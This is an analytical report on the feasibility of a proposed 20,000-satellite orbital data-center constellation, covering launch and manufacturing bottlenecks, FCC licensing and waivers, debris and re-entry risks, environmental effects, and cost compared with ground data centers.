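Pad preparation and road access can also slow a busy site, as they do at Cape Canaveral. An official quoted by ArcaMax called the time it takes to prepare a pad "the big limiter" for current rockets. But Brian Chatman, who runs the launch range there, is more worried about the roads. The Space Review reports that he has one main road on and off the base and wants a separate lane for boosters. Moving a booster after a flight can take hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If each trip took three hours and occupied the road, eleven boosters a day would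 need 33 hours of road time, more than one road could provide. Trailheads would therefore need landing areas and workshops close to the pads.

Landing stages at sea would also require ships. If each ship took four days to sail out, receive a stage and return, eleven landings a day would require 44 ships. SpaceX has used three for Falcon 9. Stages that flew back to the launch site would not need ships, but the rocket would carry less payload.

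### Which supply would run out first

The first stages would be the easier half of the rocket to supply, provided they can fly often. SpaceX has reflown a Falcon 9 booster after nine days. If Cowboy Space matched that turnaround on every flight, about 100 first stages could handle 4,000 launches a year. With a month between flights, it would need about 330.

Stages also wear out. If each lasted 20 flights, the company would have to build 200 stages and 1,800 engines a year. The best Falcon 9 boosters have flown more than 30 times, so 20 is a reasonable average to aim for.

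The upper stage has one engine, according to Matnazarov, and does not return. Cowboy Space would have to build 4,000 of these stages a year, or one every 2.2 hours.

| Item | Needed each year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Upper stages | 4,000 | 165 Falcon 9 upper stages flown in 2025 |
| Engines for both stages | 5,800 | About one SpaceX Raptor a day in late 2022 |
| GPUs | 1.44 million | About 3 million from Nvidia's Blackwell generation in its first year |
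| Solar arrays | At least 4,000 megawatts | More than 10 megawatts of cells from Cowboy Space's machinery |

Cowboy Space's current solar cell capacity is probably enough for about ten satellites a year, so cells would run out first. But the company could buy silicon cells from outside, since factories worldwide make hundreds of gigawatts of solar panels a year. It would still have to turn them into very light arrays that survive in orbit.

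GPU supply is less of a constraint than the number needed might suggest. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He was using Nvidia's old counting method, and the current method would put the total at about 3 million. Stampede would need about half that many each year. That would be a huge order, but Nvidia has already made chips in such quantities.

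Finished upper stages are the bottleneck, because no outside company makes them and each one flies only once. Cowboy Space would have to make about 4,000 a year, each with a rocket engine, a cooling system and solar wings 60 meters long. That is two and a half times the roughly 1,600 airliners that Boeing and Airbus together delivered in 2018.

The company's factory in Kent would be far too small for that. GeekWire reports that the building is a former Costco distribution center and that the property broker expects 300 jobs there. If all 300 people built upper stages, each working 1,800 hours a year, they could spend only 135 hours on each of 4,000 stages. At a more plausible 10,000 hours per stage, they would finish 54 a year, enough to sustain a fleet of 270 satellites.

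The factory would also run out of floor space. Matnazarov gives the rocket's diameter as 4.7 meters, so an upper stage about 25 meters long would cover almost 120 square meters lying on its side. If each stage spent a month on the assembly line, the factory would hold about 330 at a time. They would take up nearly 40,000 square meters, but the whole building has only 27,000.

### Launch licenses, airspace, noise and propellant

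The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States and reviews their danger to people on the ground and their effect on the environment. The approvals usually limit the number of launches a year from each site. In 2025 the US Air Force approved up to 100 SpaceX launches a year from Vandenberg in California, the main American site for polar orbits, and Stampede would need 40 times as many.

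Colvin and colleagues also ran their model with launches capped at the number regulators had approved or were reviewing. Even with demand from all the proposed data centers included, the result was only 387 launches a year across all rocket sizes.

The US government wants to raise these limits. According to Scientific American, its goal is more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, or about three a day (News Radio KOTA, *Trump to transform spaceflight from spectacle to status quo*, 2026). Stampede alone would need four times that number of launches.

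Each launch also closes airspace to protect aircraft from debris if the rocket fails. If one Trailhead launched eight times a day and each launch closed the same corridor for an hour, airlines would lose it for eight hours a day. Launching several rockets in quick succession would shorten the closures, but they would still occur in the early morning and evening, when many people want to fly. Colvin and colleagues propose tracking rockets in real time and rerouting aircraft only when something goes wrong. This could also make inland launch sites possible, although US rules may currently prevent rockets from flying over land on their way to orbit.

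Noise would be another reason to build far from towns. Big Iron's extra thrust would make each launch only about 2 decibels louder than a Falcon 9's, so the number of launches matters more. US regulators average aircraft noise over 24 hours and add 10 decibels to noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so one launch at 6 a.m. counts as much as ten in the afternoon. Landing boosters on shore would add sonic booms, which is a reason to keep landing them at sea even though that requires ships.

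Fuel is plentiful, but delivering it would take a lot of equipment. Each launch would use roughly 190 tons of methane and 650 tons of oxygen. At 4,000 launches a year, the methane would equal about 0.1 percent of U.S. natural gas use. Making the liquid oxygen would take roughly 180 megawatts of electricity around the clock, less than 1 percent of what the full fleet would generate in orbit.

If road tankers carried 20 tons each, each launch would need 42 loads, and eleven launches a day would need about 460 loads. Cape Canaveral already relies on hundreds of trucks to move fuel, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports growing demand there for power and wastewater treatment. A Trailhead would need a gas pipeline and its own oxygen plant.

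SpaceX's planned Starship launch site in Louisiana gives an idea of the cost. Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets* (2026) describes a 125,000-acre site that could eventually handle thousands of flights a year. The first flight would come in 2029, and the complete site would cost $100 billion, more than 270 times what Cowboy Space has raised.

Building that much capacity early would be risky. Scott Pace, a space policy scholar, told Scientific American that much of the demand for launchpads comes from megaconstellations and would disappear if they proved unprofitable.

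### What 10, 100 or 1,000 satellites would provide

Cowboy Space expects to sell computing from its first satellite, so it doesn't need the full fleet to begin. It would add more over the following months and years, according to the application quoted by Forrester. A fleet smaller than 20,000 is more likely. Colvin and colleagues note that most of the more than a thousand communications satellites companies proposed in the early 1990s never flew.

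The table assumes a five-year life, 360 GPUs per satellite and pads that launch as often as Falcon 9's did on average in 2025.

| Fleet | Launches a year | Time between launches | Power for computing | GPUs in orbit at launch strength | Pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 months | 10 megawatts | 3,600 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 days | 100 megawatts | 36,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.8 days | 1 gigawatt | 360,000 | 4 |
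| 20,000 | 4,000 | 2.2 hours | 20 gigawatts | 7.2 million | 73 |

Ten satellites would be a small data center by today's standards, but they could stay in constant contact with customers by passing data around a ring. If one failed, the others could take over its work. The company would need only one pad and a couple of first stages. Even so, Falcon 9 took four years to go from its first launch to its tenth. If Big Iron flew on schedule and matched that pace, the tenth satellite would launch in late 2032, when the first was almost due for retirement.

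A hundred satellites, which would match one large data center on the ground, would take 20 launches a year. That rate would be hard to reach, since Falcon 9 took eight years to get there, but one pad could handle it. Two first stages, plus a spare, would be enough if each could fly once a month. At 10,000 hours per satellite, about 110 workers could build the upper stages, so the Kent factory would probably be large enough. The company would need about twice its current solar-cell capacity.

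A thousand satellites, enough to match one of the largest AI campuses, would take 200 launches a year, more than Falcon 9 made in 2025. One four-pad Trailhead could support that many if each pad matched Falcon 9's average pace. The company would need about 17 first stages, each flying once a month, and would have to build an upper stage every working day. It would also have to buy 72,000 GPUs a year, a small share of Nvidia's output.

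## Licensing, collision risk and effects on the sky and atmosphere

Cowboy Space needs an FCC license before it can operate any Stampede satellites. It applied in May 2026 and was still waiting in early December. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that by 25 November the FCC had approved only one application for orbital data centers, SpaceX's.

### Why a satellite that uses lasers needs a radio license

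The FCC regulates radio, which US rules define as waves below 3,000 gigahertz. The infrared light in a typical data laser has a frequency of about 200,000 gigahertz, so if Stampede satellites used only lasers, the FCC would have no frequencies to assign.

But each satellite would also carry a backup radio. According to New Space Economy, the company would use it just after launch, during orbit changes, at the end of the satellite's life, and in emergencies when the lasers don't work. A tumbling satellite can't keep a narrow laser beam on a ground station, so the radio may be the only way to regain control.

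The company has asked for two bands, each 500 megahertz wide, but would use channels of only 1 to 10 megahertz within them. It has offered to accept interference from other users and not to cause any. Although the request is modest, the FCC reviews the whole satellite, because it must decide whether a license serves the public interest and it requires every applicant to plan for debris. The FAA licenses the rocket separately.

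### From the application to a request for missing details

The FCC lists the application's filing date as 11 May, the day Bhatt announced the company's new name, but press reports, including isstracker.pl's, give 14 May. According to the application, Bhatt and his affiliates hold about 65 percent of the voting stock.

On the FCC's standard form, Cowboy Space describes only four sample satellites, at altitudes of 830 to 860 kilometers. The plan for 20,000 is in the attached documents. The company has asked for permission to launch the fleet, but it conceded that the satellite's design was unfinished and that it would need a change to its license before starting service.

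On 12 June, the FCC accepted the application for filing, which means it looked complete enough to review. The FCC kept the right to send it back. Six days later, Yaffe and two outside lawyers presented the project to one commissioner and to the staff of another.

On July 8, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the FCC to stop licensing orbital data centers until it had studied their combined effects. The environmental law group Earthjustice published their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). The Secure World Foundation objected on July 10 in its *Comments on Cowboy Space's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026), which deal mainly with safety in orbit.

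The FCC's 28 August request for missing details, including the satellite's size, was a deficiency letter from its Space Bureau, according to Nexithon Technologies. SatNews reported it two weeks later in *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026).

These are basic questions. The FCC's template for debris plans includes a satellite's area-to-mass ratio, and the same ratio if its solar arrays fail to open. NASA's guidance for commercial applicants lists dimensions and masses as the minimum information. Cowboy Space has since published the dimensions but not a final mass. No formal reply to the letter had been found by early December.

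### The waivers and what they would change

Cowboy Space wants the FCC to waive seven rules. Three of the requests are technical, covering the radio channels and the limits of the application form. The other four concern three larger obligations:

- **The processing round.** When a company applies to share frequencies for a constellation, the FCC normally invites competitors to apply by a set date and considers them together. This keeps the first applicant from taking the best spectrum. Cowboy Space argues that it would use too little spectrum to shut anyone out.
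- **The bond.** A licensee normally posts a financial guarantee that starts at $1 million and rises to $5 million, and can lose it by failing to build the system.
- **The deployment deadlines.** Half the satellites must be in orbit within six years of the license and the rest within nine.

The bond and the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding spectrum. Cowboy Space says it wouldn't hoard any because its satellites would rely on lasers. The company argues that it should grow with demand rather than "artificially forcing deployment based on a regulatory mandate," according to Via Satellite.

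The bond is a minor matter for a company that has raised $365 million, but the deadlines are a serious problem. SpaceX asked for the same relief in its application and received a more lenient schedule, but no exemption. It must have one satellite in orbit within seven years, 10 percent within nine, half within twelve and all of them within fourteen.

The table shows how both schedules would apply to Stampede if it were licensed in March 2027. The last column is based on the assumption that Big Iron flies twice in 2029, doubles its launches every year and never fails.

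| Schedule | Deadline | Satellites due | Satellites launched by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | March 2033 | 10,000 | 30 |
| Standard | March 2036 | 20,000 | About 250 |
| SpaceX's | March 2034 | 1 | About 60 |
| SpaceX's | March 2036 | 2,000 | About 250 |
| SpaceX's | March 2039 | 10,000 | About 2,000 |
| SpaceX's | March 2041 | 20,000 | About 8,200 |

Even with SpaceX's schedule and very fast growth, Cowboy Space would miss every deadline after the first. The usual penalty limits the license to the satellites already in orbit, which would hurt a company still expanding.

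The FCC has been flexible with other companies. Amazon had 331 satellites in orbit and needed 1,616 by July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026). The FCC waived that deadline but imposed a 20-month spectrum penalty, according to the headline of Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). A similar penalty would have little effect on a company that uses radio only as a backup.

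Cowboy Space is right that the deadlines were written with spectrum in mind. But 20,000 large satellites would also take up room in orbit, and a license with no deadlines could discourage other companies from using the same altitudes for years.

### The case for licensing a few satellites first

The Secure World Foundation wants the FCC to deny or defer all the waivers until Cowboy Space supplies enough detail to judge the risks of the full fleet. The FCC would then license the system in phases, with the company flying a small number of satellites, reporting on how they performed, and receiving permission for more after meeting set targets. The foundation also proposed a separate public inquiry into very large constellations, drawing on NASA and other agencies.

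Its main argument is that a risk that looks small for one satellite becomes large for thousands. About 16,000 active satellites were in low orbit in July, so Stampede alone would more than double the total. If every satellite only just met the usual limits, each generation of 20,000 would bring:

- 200 satellites disabled by small debris and left in orbit, at a 1 percent risk each
- 20 collisions with large objects, at a risk of 1 in 1,000 each
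- 2 people killed or injured by falling debris, at a risk of 1 in 10,000 each

Cowboy Space has promised to meet the first two limits, but it may count the risk of a large collision as zero as long as a satellite can steer out of the way. Starcloud has gone further than Cowboy Space's general promises by filing an *Orbital Debris Assessment Report* in the format the FCC recommends.

Cowboy Space had not publicly replied to the foundation by early December. In the June slides, Yaffe said only that the company would follow FCC rules and best practices for safety.

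Phased licensing would delay the company only slightly. Under the fast growth shown in the table, a first license for 100 satellites would last until 2034. The strongest objection is that investors may not pay for a large factory if the FCC could later refuse permission to use its output. Setting the targets in the first license would reduce that risk. Cowboy Space also says it can start a business with one satellite and will need a license change when the design is ready. An initial license for all 20,000 is therefore hard to justify on practical grounds.

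### How long a dead satellite would stay up

At 700 to 1,000 kilometers, the air is extremely thin but still slows a satellite slightly. For a circular orbit:

altitude lost per orbit = 2π × drag coefficient × (area ÷ mass) × air density × orbit radius²

The drag on a satellite depends heavily on its height, because air density falls by a factor of about 12 between 700 and 1,000 kilometers. Drag also depends on the satellite's shape. A tumbling Stampede satellite with its wings and radiators open would present an average of about 2,300 square meters to the air, compared with about 100 square meters for the bare stage if the wings never opened.

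The table assumes a mass of 22.5 tons (the middle of the range reported in May), a drag coefficient of 2.2 and average solar activity.

| Starting altitude | Time to fall with wings open | Time to fall if the wings never opened |
|---|---|---|
| 700 km | About 5 years | About 120 years |
| 800 km | About 20 years | About 400 years |
| 900 km | About 50 years | About 1,200 years |
| 1,000 km | About 120 years | About 2,700 years |

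The FCC requires operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their mission. Only a satellite at the bottom of Stampede's altitude range, with its wings open, would come close to meeting that deadline without using its engines. A satellite that failed during deployment would be the worst case, which is why the FCC's question about unopened arrays is important.

A working satellite could turn its wings face-on to the airflow and fall without using propellant, in about three years from 700 kilometers or about eleven from 800. Higher satellites would need thrusters. Lowering one side of the orbit into the atmosphere takes a speed change of about 180 meters per second from 700 kilometers and 260 from 1,000. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometers per second, this would require 2 to 2.7 tons of propellant, a lot for a satellite whose weight budget is already tight.

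If disposal failed for 1 percent of 20,000 satellites, 200 would remain in orbit. Each new generation of satellites would leave another 200, or about 40 a year. Each satellite would weigh 20 to 25 tons, compared with about 8 tons for Envisat, a dead European satellite that debris experts have worried about since 2012. Together, 200 of them would weigh 4,000 to 5,000 tons. The DarkSky petition cites an estimate by the G7 countries' science academies that all the debris now in orbit weighs about 10,000 tons.

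Keeping disposal failures to 20 per generation would require disposal to work 99.9 percent of the time. Flying lower, near 700 kilometers, would also help because failed satellites would fall out of orbit much sooner. The satellites would receive less radiation there, but they would face longer eclipses and more drag.

### Collisions and avoidance maneuvers

Near 800 kilometers, about 15 tracked objects pass through each square kilometer of space in a year. This is a round number, but it gives a fair idea of the risk:

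expected hits = objects per square kilometer per year × area × years

A satellite with a cross-section of 2,300 square meters would be hit about once every 29 years if it never maneuvered. Over a five-year life, it would have about a 16 percent chance of being hit, while the FCC's limit is 0.1 percent. A fleet of 20,000 such satellites would be hit nearly 700 times a year. Cowboy Space can meet the limit only if its satellites reliably steer out of the way.

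Most hits would tear a hole in a thin wing or radiator. The solid stage makes up only about 4 percent of the area, but a hit there could be far worse. At 10 kilometers per second, an object of about 18 kilograms carries enough energy to shatter a 22.5-ton satellite. NASA's standard breakup formula predicts that this would create about 9,000 fragments larger than 10 centimeters. According to the petition, 28,000 objects that large are in orbit today.

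Those fragments could hit other satellites and produce more fragments. This chain reaction is called the Kessler syndrome, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, who described it with a colleague in 1978. The G7 academies say predicting when it would begin is difficult.

The number of avoidance maneuvers depends on how close other objects are allowed to come. If each satellite moved whenever a tracked object was expected to pass within 500 meters, it would move about 12 times a year. The full fleet would make about 236,000 maneuvers a year, or about one every two minutes. A limit of one kilometer would quadruple the number of maneuvers.

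Avoiding collisions would take little propellant. A change in speed of less than a centimeter per second, made half a day ahead, moves a satellite a kilometer along its orbit and uses about 100 grams. Coordination is harder, because operators need precise forecasts of one another's positions, and two satellites that both dodge can still collide. The US government's new traffic coordination system was still transitioning to full operation in July, according to the Secure World Foundation.

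Cowboy Space says it chose its altitudes partly to reduce overlap with other large constellations in similar orbits. That argument is weaker now that SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin have all applied for altitudes that overlap with Stampede's. SpaceX's license covers satellites 70 to 75 meters long at altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Many satellites in these constellations would follow the line between day and night, some moving north and others south over the same side of the Earth. Two that met head-on would approach each other at about 15 kilometers per second.

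Dead satellites can't maneuver to avoid collisions. If 200 were drifting at an altitude of about 800 kilometers, a tracked object would hit one of their stages about once every three years. Most of those objects would be too light to shatter the stage, but every working satellite nearby would also have to avoid the 200 dead ones.

### What happens when a steel stage comes down

Most satellites contain a lot of aluminum, which melts at about 660 degrees Celsius and largely burns up during re-entry. Stainless steel melts at about 1,400 degrees, so more of it can reach the ground. In 1997 a 250-kilogram steel tank from a Delta II rocket's upper stage landed largely intact near a farmhouse in Texas.

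The usual limit on the risk to people is 1 in 10,000 per re-entry. Earth averages about 16 people per square kilometer, so a satellite that comes down at random can endanger at most about 6 square meters of ground without exceeding that limit. If a stage 25 meters long and 4.7 meters wide landed in one piece, it would endanger about 130 square meters, about 20 times the limit. In practice it would break up, but heavy pieces could still exceed the limit.

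Cowboy Space will therefore probably have to aim its satellites at empty ocean. To drop from 250 kilometers within half an orbit, a 22.5-ton satellite would need about 500 newtons of thrust for 45 minutes. Small electric thrusters are far too weak, and the main engine would probably break the open wings. The satellite would need either stronger thrusters or a way to fold or discard its wings without leaving them in orbit.

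If each of the 20,000 satellites lasted five years, an average of 4,000 would re-enter each year. Even if each met the casualty risk limit of 1 in 10,000 exactly, the expected number of casualties would be 0.4 a year. Operators could greatly reduce the risk from working satellites by steering them to re-enter over the ocean, but they couldn't steer satellites that had failed.

Satellites that burn up on re-entry also leave metal in the upper atmosphere. The DarkSky petition cites research suggesting that about 40 percent of a satellite's mass can survive re-entry. At that rate, the other 60 percent of Stampede's re-entering mass would add about 54,000 tons of material a year, more than three times the roughly 15,000 tons that arrive naturally as meteoroids.

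Aluminum forms fine particles of alumina as it burns. Alumina reflects sunlight and can speed up reactions that destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Researchers have already found metals from spacecraft in particles in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. Nobody knows how large an effect so much more metal would have.

Steel reduces the amount of alumina but increases the danger on the ground. A satellite designed to burn up completely would be less dangerous on the ground but would produce more alumina. Re-entry over the ocean protects people in both cases but doesn't reduce the effects on the upper atmosphere.

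### Exhaust from 4,000 launches a year

The launches would produce a small part of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Each launch would burn 190 tons of methane and produce about 520 tons of carbon dioxide, so 4,000 launches a year would emit about 2.1 million tons, roughly 0.2 percent of what aircraft emit.

Soot is more worrying because rockets release it directly into the stratosphere. Rain can't wash it out there, so it stays for years, absorbing sunlight and warming the air. The petition cites a study that estimated the effect of 1,000 launches a year by rockets burning hydrocarbon fuel. After ten years, their soot would upset the Earth's energy balance about as much as airliners do. Stampede would need four times as many launches.

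Methane usually produces less soot than the fuels used in the highest soot estimates, but Cowboy Space has published no measurements for Clydesdale. If half the methane burned above 15 kilometers and one part in a thousand became soot, the full launch rate would add 380 tons a year to the roughly 1,000 tons that all rockets emit now. If the upper stage burned ammonia, its exhaust would contain no soot, because ammonia has no carbon.

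### How bright the satellites would look

Dawn-dusk satellites are most visible after sunset and before sunrise, when the ground is dark but they are still in sunlight. Just after sunset, about 3,000 of a full fleet of 20,000 would be above the horizon. At 30 degrees from the equator, the latitude of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, some would be in view for two to three hours after 6 p.m. local solar time, and again before 6 a.m. They would be out of view in the middle of the night, but astronomers use twilight to search for asteroids that appear close to the Sun.

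The stage may look brighter than the solar wings. The wings would face the Sun, so people on the dark side of the Earth would mostly see their edges or unlit backs. A matte white surface with the stage's cross-section, lit from the side at 850 kilometers, would shine at about magnitude 1, as bright as some of the brightest stars. Astronomers ask operators to keep satellites at magnitude 7 or fainter (higher magnitudes are fainter). At magnitude 1, the stage would be about 250 times brighter than that limit.

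Painting the satellite black would make it fainter but harder to cool, because its skin would absorb more sunlight. A mirror-like surface that directs reflections away from the ground might work better, but it would need a special coating because ordinary mirrors radiate heat poorly.

The radiators would also glow in infrared. At 60°C, they would be brightest at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, where the atmosphere is fairly clear and some ground-based telescopes observe. Sending data by laser would avoid much of the interference with radio telescopes, although the computers could still leak radio noise.

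Cowboy Space's application has two sentences on astronomy, according to the petition. In them, the company promises to limit reflections but doesn't say how or give a target brightness. The petition also cites projections that the Rubin observatory will lose 10 percent of its observing time to today's Starlink and OneWeb satellites alone.

### The petition for an environmental review

DarkSky International and the other petitioners asked for one study of all the proposed orbital data centers, because the effects would add up. US law requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions. The petitioners rely on a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that agencies must consider related proposals together if their combined effects would be significant.

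The FCC's environmental rules, last overhauled in 1986, presume that its licenses have no significant environmental effect. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FCC had not explained why this presumption still made sense for large satellite constellations. The FCC has instead proposed to exclude satellites from the rules altogether, arguing that their effects occur outside the United States. The petitioners answer that falling debris, ozone loss and a brighter night sky would affect people in the country.

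Their scientific argument is strong, since nobody has studied re-entries and launches on this scale in practice, but their legal position is weaker. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected DarkSky's challenge to a license for Starlink satellites that the FCC had granted without an environmental assessment.

The FCC also ruled against the petitioners in the SpaceX case. Smith reports that the agency said effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed." Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, notes that the FCC granted the license without a bond or an environmental review. He previously worked for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed SpaceX's application.

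According to the petition, NASA also told the FCC that SpaceX's promises on debris "cannot be considered viable" without more detail on disposal. NASA had similar concerns about Starcloud and Blue Origin, whose applications were still pending in late November. In July the FCC approved a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to light the ground at night with mirrors in space, although the astronomical society had petitioned the agency to deny it.

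The FCC granted part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). AiSeek's *FCC authorizes up to 1 million SpaceX Starmind satellites* (2026) reports that the deferred part includes a plan to move satellites orbiting above 600 kilometers into higher "graveyard" orbits instead of bringing them down. All of Stampede's orbits are above 600 kilometers, so Cowboy Space should expect close questions about how it will dispose of its satellites.

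SpaceX waited almost ten months for its license. A similar wait would give Cowboy Space an answer in March 2027, well over a year before Big Iron's planned first flight. On the evidence so far, the FCC is more likely to grant a license with conditions than to refuse one. The company would still have to finish the satellite's design and get the FCC to approve it before starting service.

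## Cost compared with a data center on the ground

According to Nexithon Technologies, Bhatt says Big Iron puts Cowboy Space on a path to matching and then undercutting the cost of computing on the ground. The article puts parity at "around 2031" but supports the date with no quotation or document. There is no known first-hand source for it either, so 2031 is best treated as a reported goal. In the June slides, Yaffe promised "free and abundant energy" and much lower infrastructure costs without naming a year. The small print describes the company's cost estimates as illustrative.

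If Big Iron flies twice in 2029 and doubles its launches every year, Cowboy Space will have launched only 14 satellites by the end of 2031. The company would still be learning to build its satellites while having to match the costs of the mature ground data center industry.

### What a megawatt costs on the ground

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) estimates the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center using data from Nvidia and the research group Epoch AI. The table converts those figures to one megawatt and includes five years of running costs.

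| Item | Cost on the ground, per megawatt | What a Stampede satellite needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $12–20 million | The same hardware |
| Networking | $1–2 million | Similar equipment, plus lasers |
| Electrical equipment | $14–18 million | Solar wings and small batteries |
| Cooling | $5–10 million | Radiators, pumps and ammonia |
| Land and construction | $7–12 million | The upper stage and a launch |
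| Water and utility connections | $0.5–1 million | Nothing |
| Electricity, five years | $3 million | Nothing |
| Staff, five years | $0.5–1 million | Controllers on the ground |
| Maintenance and taxes, five years | About $1 million | Ground stations and spare capacity |

Chips make up 35 to 40 percent of van Berkel's construction cost, but about two-thirds of the five-year total in Forethought's analysis. Part of the gap comes from the price of the chips, which Forethought puts at $25.6 million per megawatt. Most of the rest comes from how each counts the cost of the building. Van Berkel includes all of it, while Forethought assumes the building lasts 20 years and charges a quarter of its cost to each five-year period. Treating van Berkel's figures the same way brings chips to about half the total.

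Cowboy Space would have to buy those chips too. At Forethought's price, each of the five racks in a Stampede satellite would cost about $5.1 million, or $71,000 per GPU. The racks would cost the same in orbit, and free sunlight would replace only the electricity, which is less than a tenth of the five-year cost on the ground.

### How much a satellite and its launch may cost

Data centers in orbit and on the ground need the same chips, so Cowboy Space has to compete on the cost of everything else. On the ground, a constant one-megawatt load uses 43,800 megawatt-hours over five years, which costs $3.07 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. Turyshev puts the building, power and cooling equipment at $10 million to $40 million per megawatt. If that equipment and building cost $25 million, the midpoint, and last 20 years, five years' use costs $6.25 million.

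break-even budget = $3.07 million + $6.25 million ≈ $9.3 million

That budget has to pay for one upper stage with its wings and radiators, one launch, and the satellite's share of development costs. The calculation leaves out staff and maintenance because Cowboy Space would have similar costs for controllers and ground stations. It also ignores interest, which at 8 percent a year would raise the budget to $12.6 million because the owner of a building ties up money for much longer.

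Failures shrink the budget quickly. With the chips included, the same megawatt costs $34.9 million over five years on the ground. If a satellite delivers only part of that computing:

budget = share delivered × $34.9 million − $25.6 million for chips

The table assumes, as before, that the price of computing halves every two years, so the early years are worth the most.

| Case | Budget for the stage, launch and development |
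|---|---|
| Five years, no failures | $9.3 million |
| Satellite lasts ten years | $15.5 million |
| Satellite lasts three years | $1.8 million |
| 9 percent of GPUs fail each year | $7.5 million |
| One satellite in 20 lost at launch | $7.6 million |
| One satellite in ten lost at launch | $5.8 million |
| 9 percent GPU failures and one satellite in 20 lost | $5.8 million |

Failed GPUs affect the comparison less than the formula implies, because an operator on the ground also has to pay for replacements. The 9 percent case therefore only spreads the cost of the satellite over fewer working chips. Losing a satellite also means losing its $25.6 million of chips. If Cowboy Space lost slightly more than one in four satellites, it would have no budget left for the satellites themselves.

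Early wear on the chips would be almost as costly. Forethought warns that at altitudes of 800 to 1,000 kilometers, radiation could start to degrade even shielded chips within one or two years.

### What launch prices do to the budget

Turyshev puts the public price of a Falcon 9 launch at about $3,400 per kilogram to low orbit. Forethought puts the present cost of reaching orbit at roughly $1,500 a kilogram. A separate satellite carrying Stampede's equipment would weigh about 18 tons, by the earlier estimate. The table shows how much money would be left to build that satellite after paying for the launch.

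| Launch price per kilogram | Cost of launching 18 tons | Left if nothing fails | Left with GPU failures and one satellite in 20 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 | $61 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1,500 | $27 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $250 | $4.5 million | $4.8 million | $1.3 million |
| $100 | $1.8 million | $7.5 million | $4.0 million |
| $50 | $0.9 million | $8.4 million | $4.9 million |

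Cowboy Space would pay its own costs instead of a market price, and Falcon 9 suggests what those might be. Elon Musk said in 2020 that flying a reused Falcon 9 cost SpaceX about $15 million, including $10 million for the new upper stage. If Big Iron's other launch costs were also $5 million, $4.3 million would be left for the upper stage and everything on it. Falcon 9's upper stage costs more than twice that, and it has no solar wings, radiators or lasers.

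The solar array could be cheap if it uses ordinary silicon cells, as SpaceX's Starlink satellites do. Forethought estimates that a Starlink-like array would cost $1.2 million per megawatt, including extra panels to offset the 8 percent of output the cells lose each year. Radiation-resistant cells would cost at least $50 million, which makes silicon almost the only economical choice. But the Starlink-like array would weigh 17.6 tons, and even Forethought's lightest design would weigh 8.4 tons, while Big Iron's payload seems to allow only 5.

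Even if Cowboy Space eventually spends only $20 million on each 20-ton satellite and its launch, not counting the chips, its computing would cost about 30 percent more than on the ground with no failures, and about 50 percent more with the failures in the table's last column. The difference is no larger because chips make up so much of the cost both in orbit and on the ground.

Development costs matter most at the beginning. If the rocket and satellite took $1 billion to develop, that would add $71 million to the cost of each satellite when spread over the first 14, but only $1 million when spread over 1,000. The company therefore can't reach cost parity in 2031 if development is included, and probably won't even if it is excluded.

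### What an earlier start is worth

A customer might accept a higher price to get computing sooner, because waits for power on the ground are long in many places. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) gives a range of five to 15 years, while Forethought puts grid queues at five years in many US regions. Local opposition adds to the delay. It had blocked or held up more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025, according to an industry tracker's estimate cited by Forethought.

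Demand is growing fast enough to make those queues worse. Turyshev calculates that US data centers will need 17 to 46 gigawatts more power on average in 2028 than in 2023. All 20,000 Stampede satellites would cover little more than the low end of that range.

The value of starting a year earlier depends on how much rent the GPUs can earn. If GPUs lose half their value every two years, a megawatt's worth loses about $7.5 million in its first year, and the building and electricity add $1.9 million in costs. At $3 an hour each, its 360 GPUs would bring in $9.5 million, so the extra year would be worth almost nothing. It would be worth about $3 million at $4 an hour and more than $6 million at $5. A shortage of computing would raise rents, making it more valuable to skip the queue.

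Building in orbit avoids the queue for power, but it is also slow. A developer who joined a five-year queue in December 2026 would get power in December 2031. By then, under the fast growth assumed above, Cowboy Space would have about 14 megawatts in orbit. A single large data center on the ground could use seven times as much.

Developers can also generate their own power. xAI, Musk's AI company, installed gas generators at its site in Memphis and had the data center running in 122 days, according to Forethought. A combination of solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine would cost about $5.6 million per megawatt over five years, including fuel. That is $2.5 million more than grid electricity, assuming the equipment is worthless afterward. When Forethought spreads the equipment's cost over 20 years, the whole data center is slightly cheaper than one on the grid.

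Gas turbines also have waiting lists of several years. A developer who can't get one could rely on solar panels and 80 hours of batteries, which would cost about $20 million per megawatt. Orbit compares much better with that cost, although batteries are getting cheaper and the ground equipment would outlast several satellites.

Cowboy Space may be able to deliver quickly in the 2030s, once it has a rocket, a factory and a license, but it can't help a customer who needs power in 2027.

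### Forethought's six scenarios

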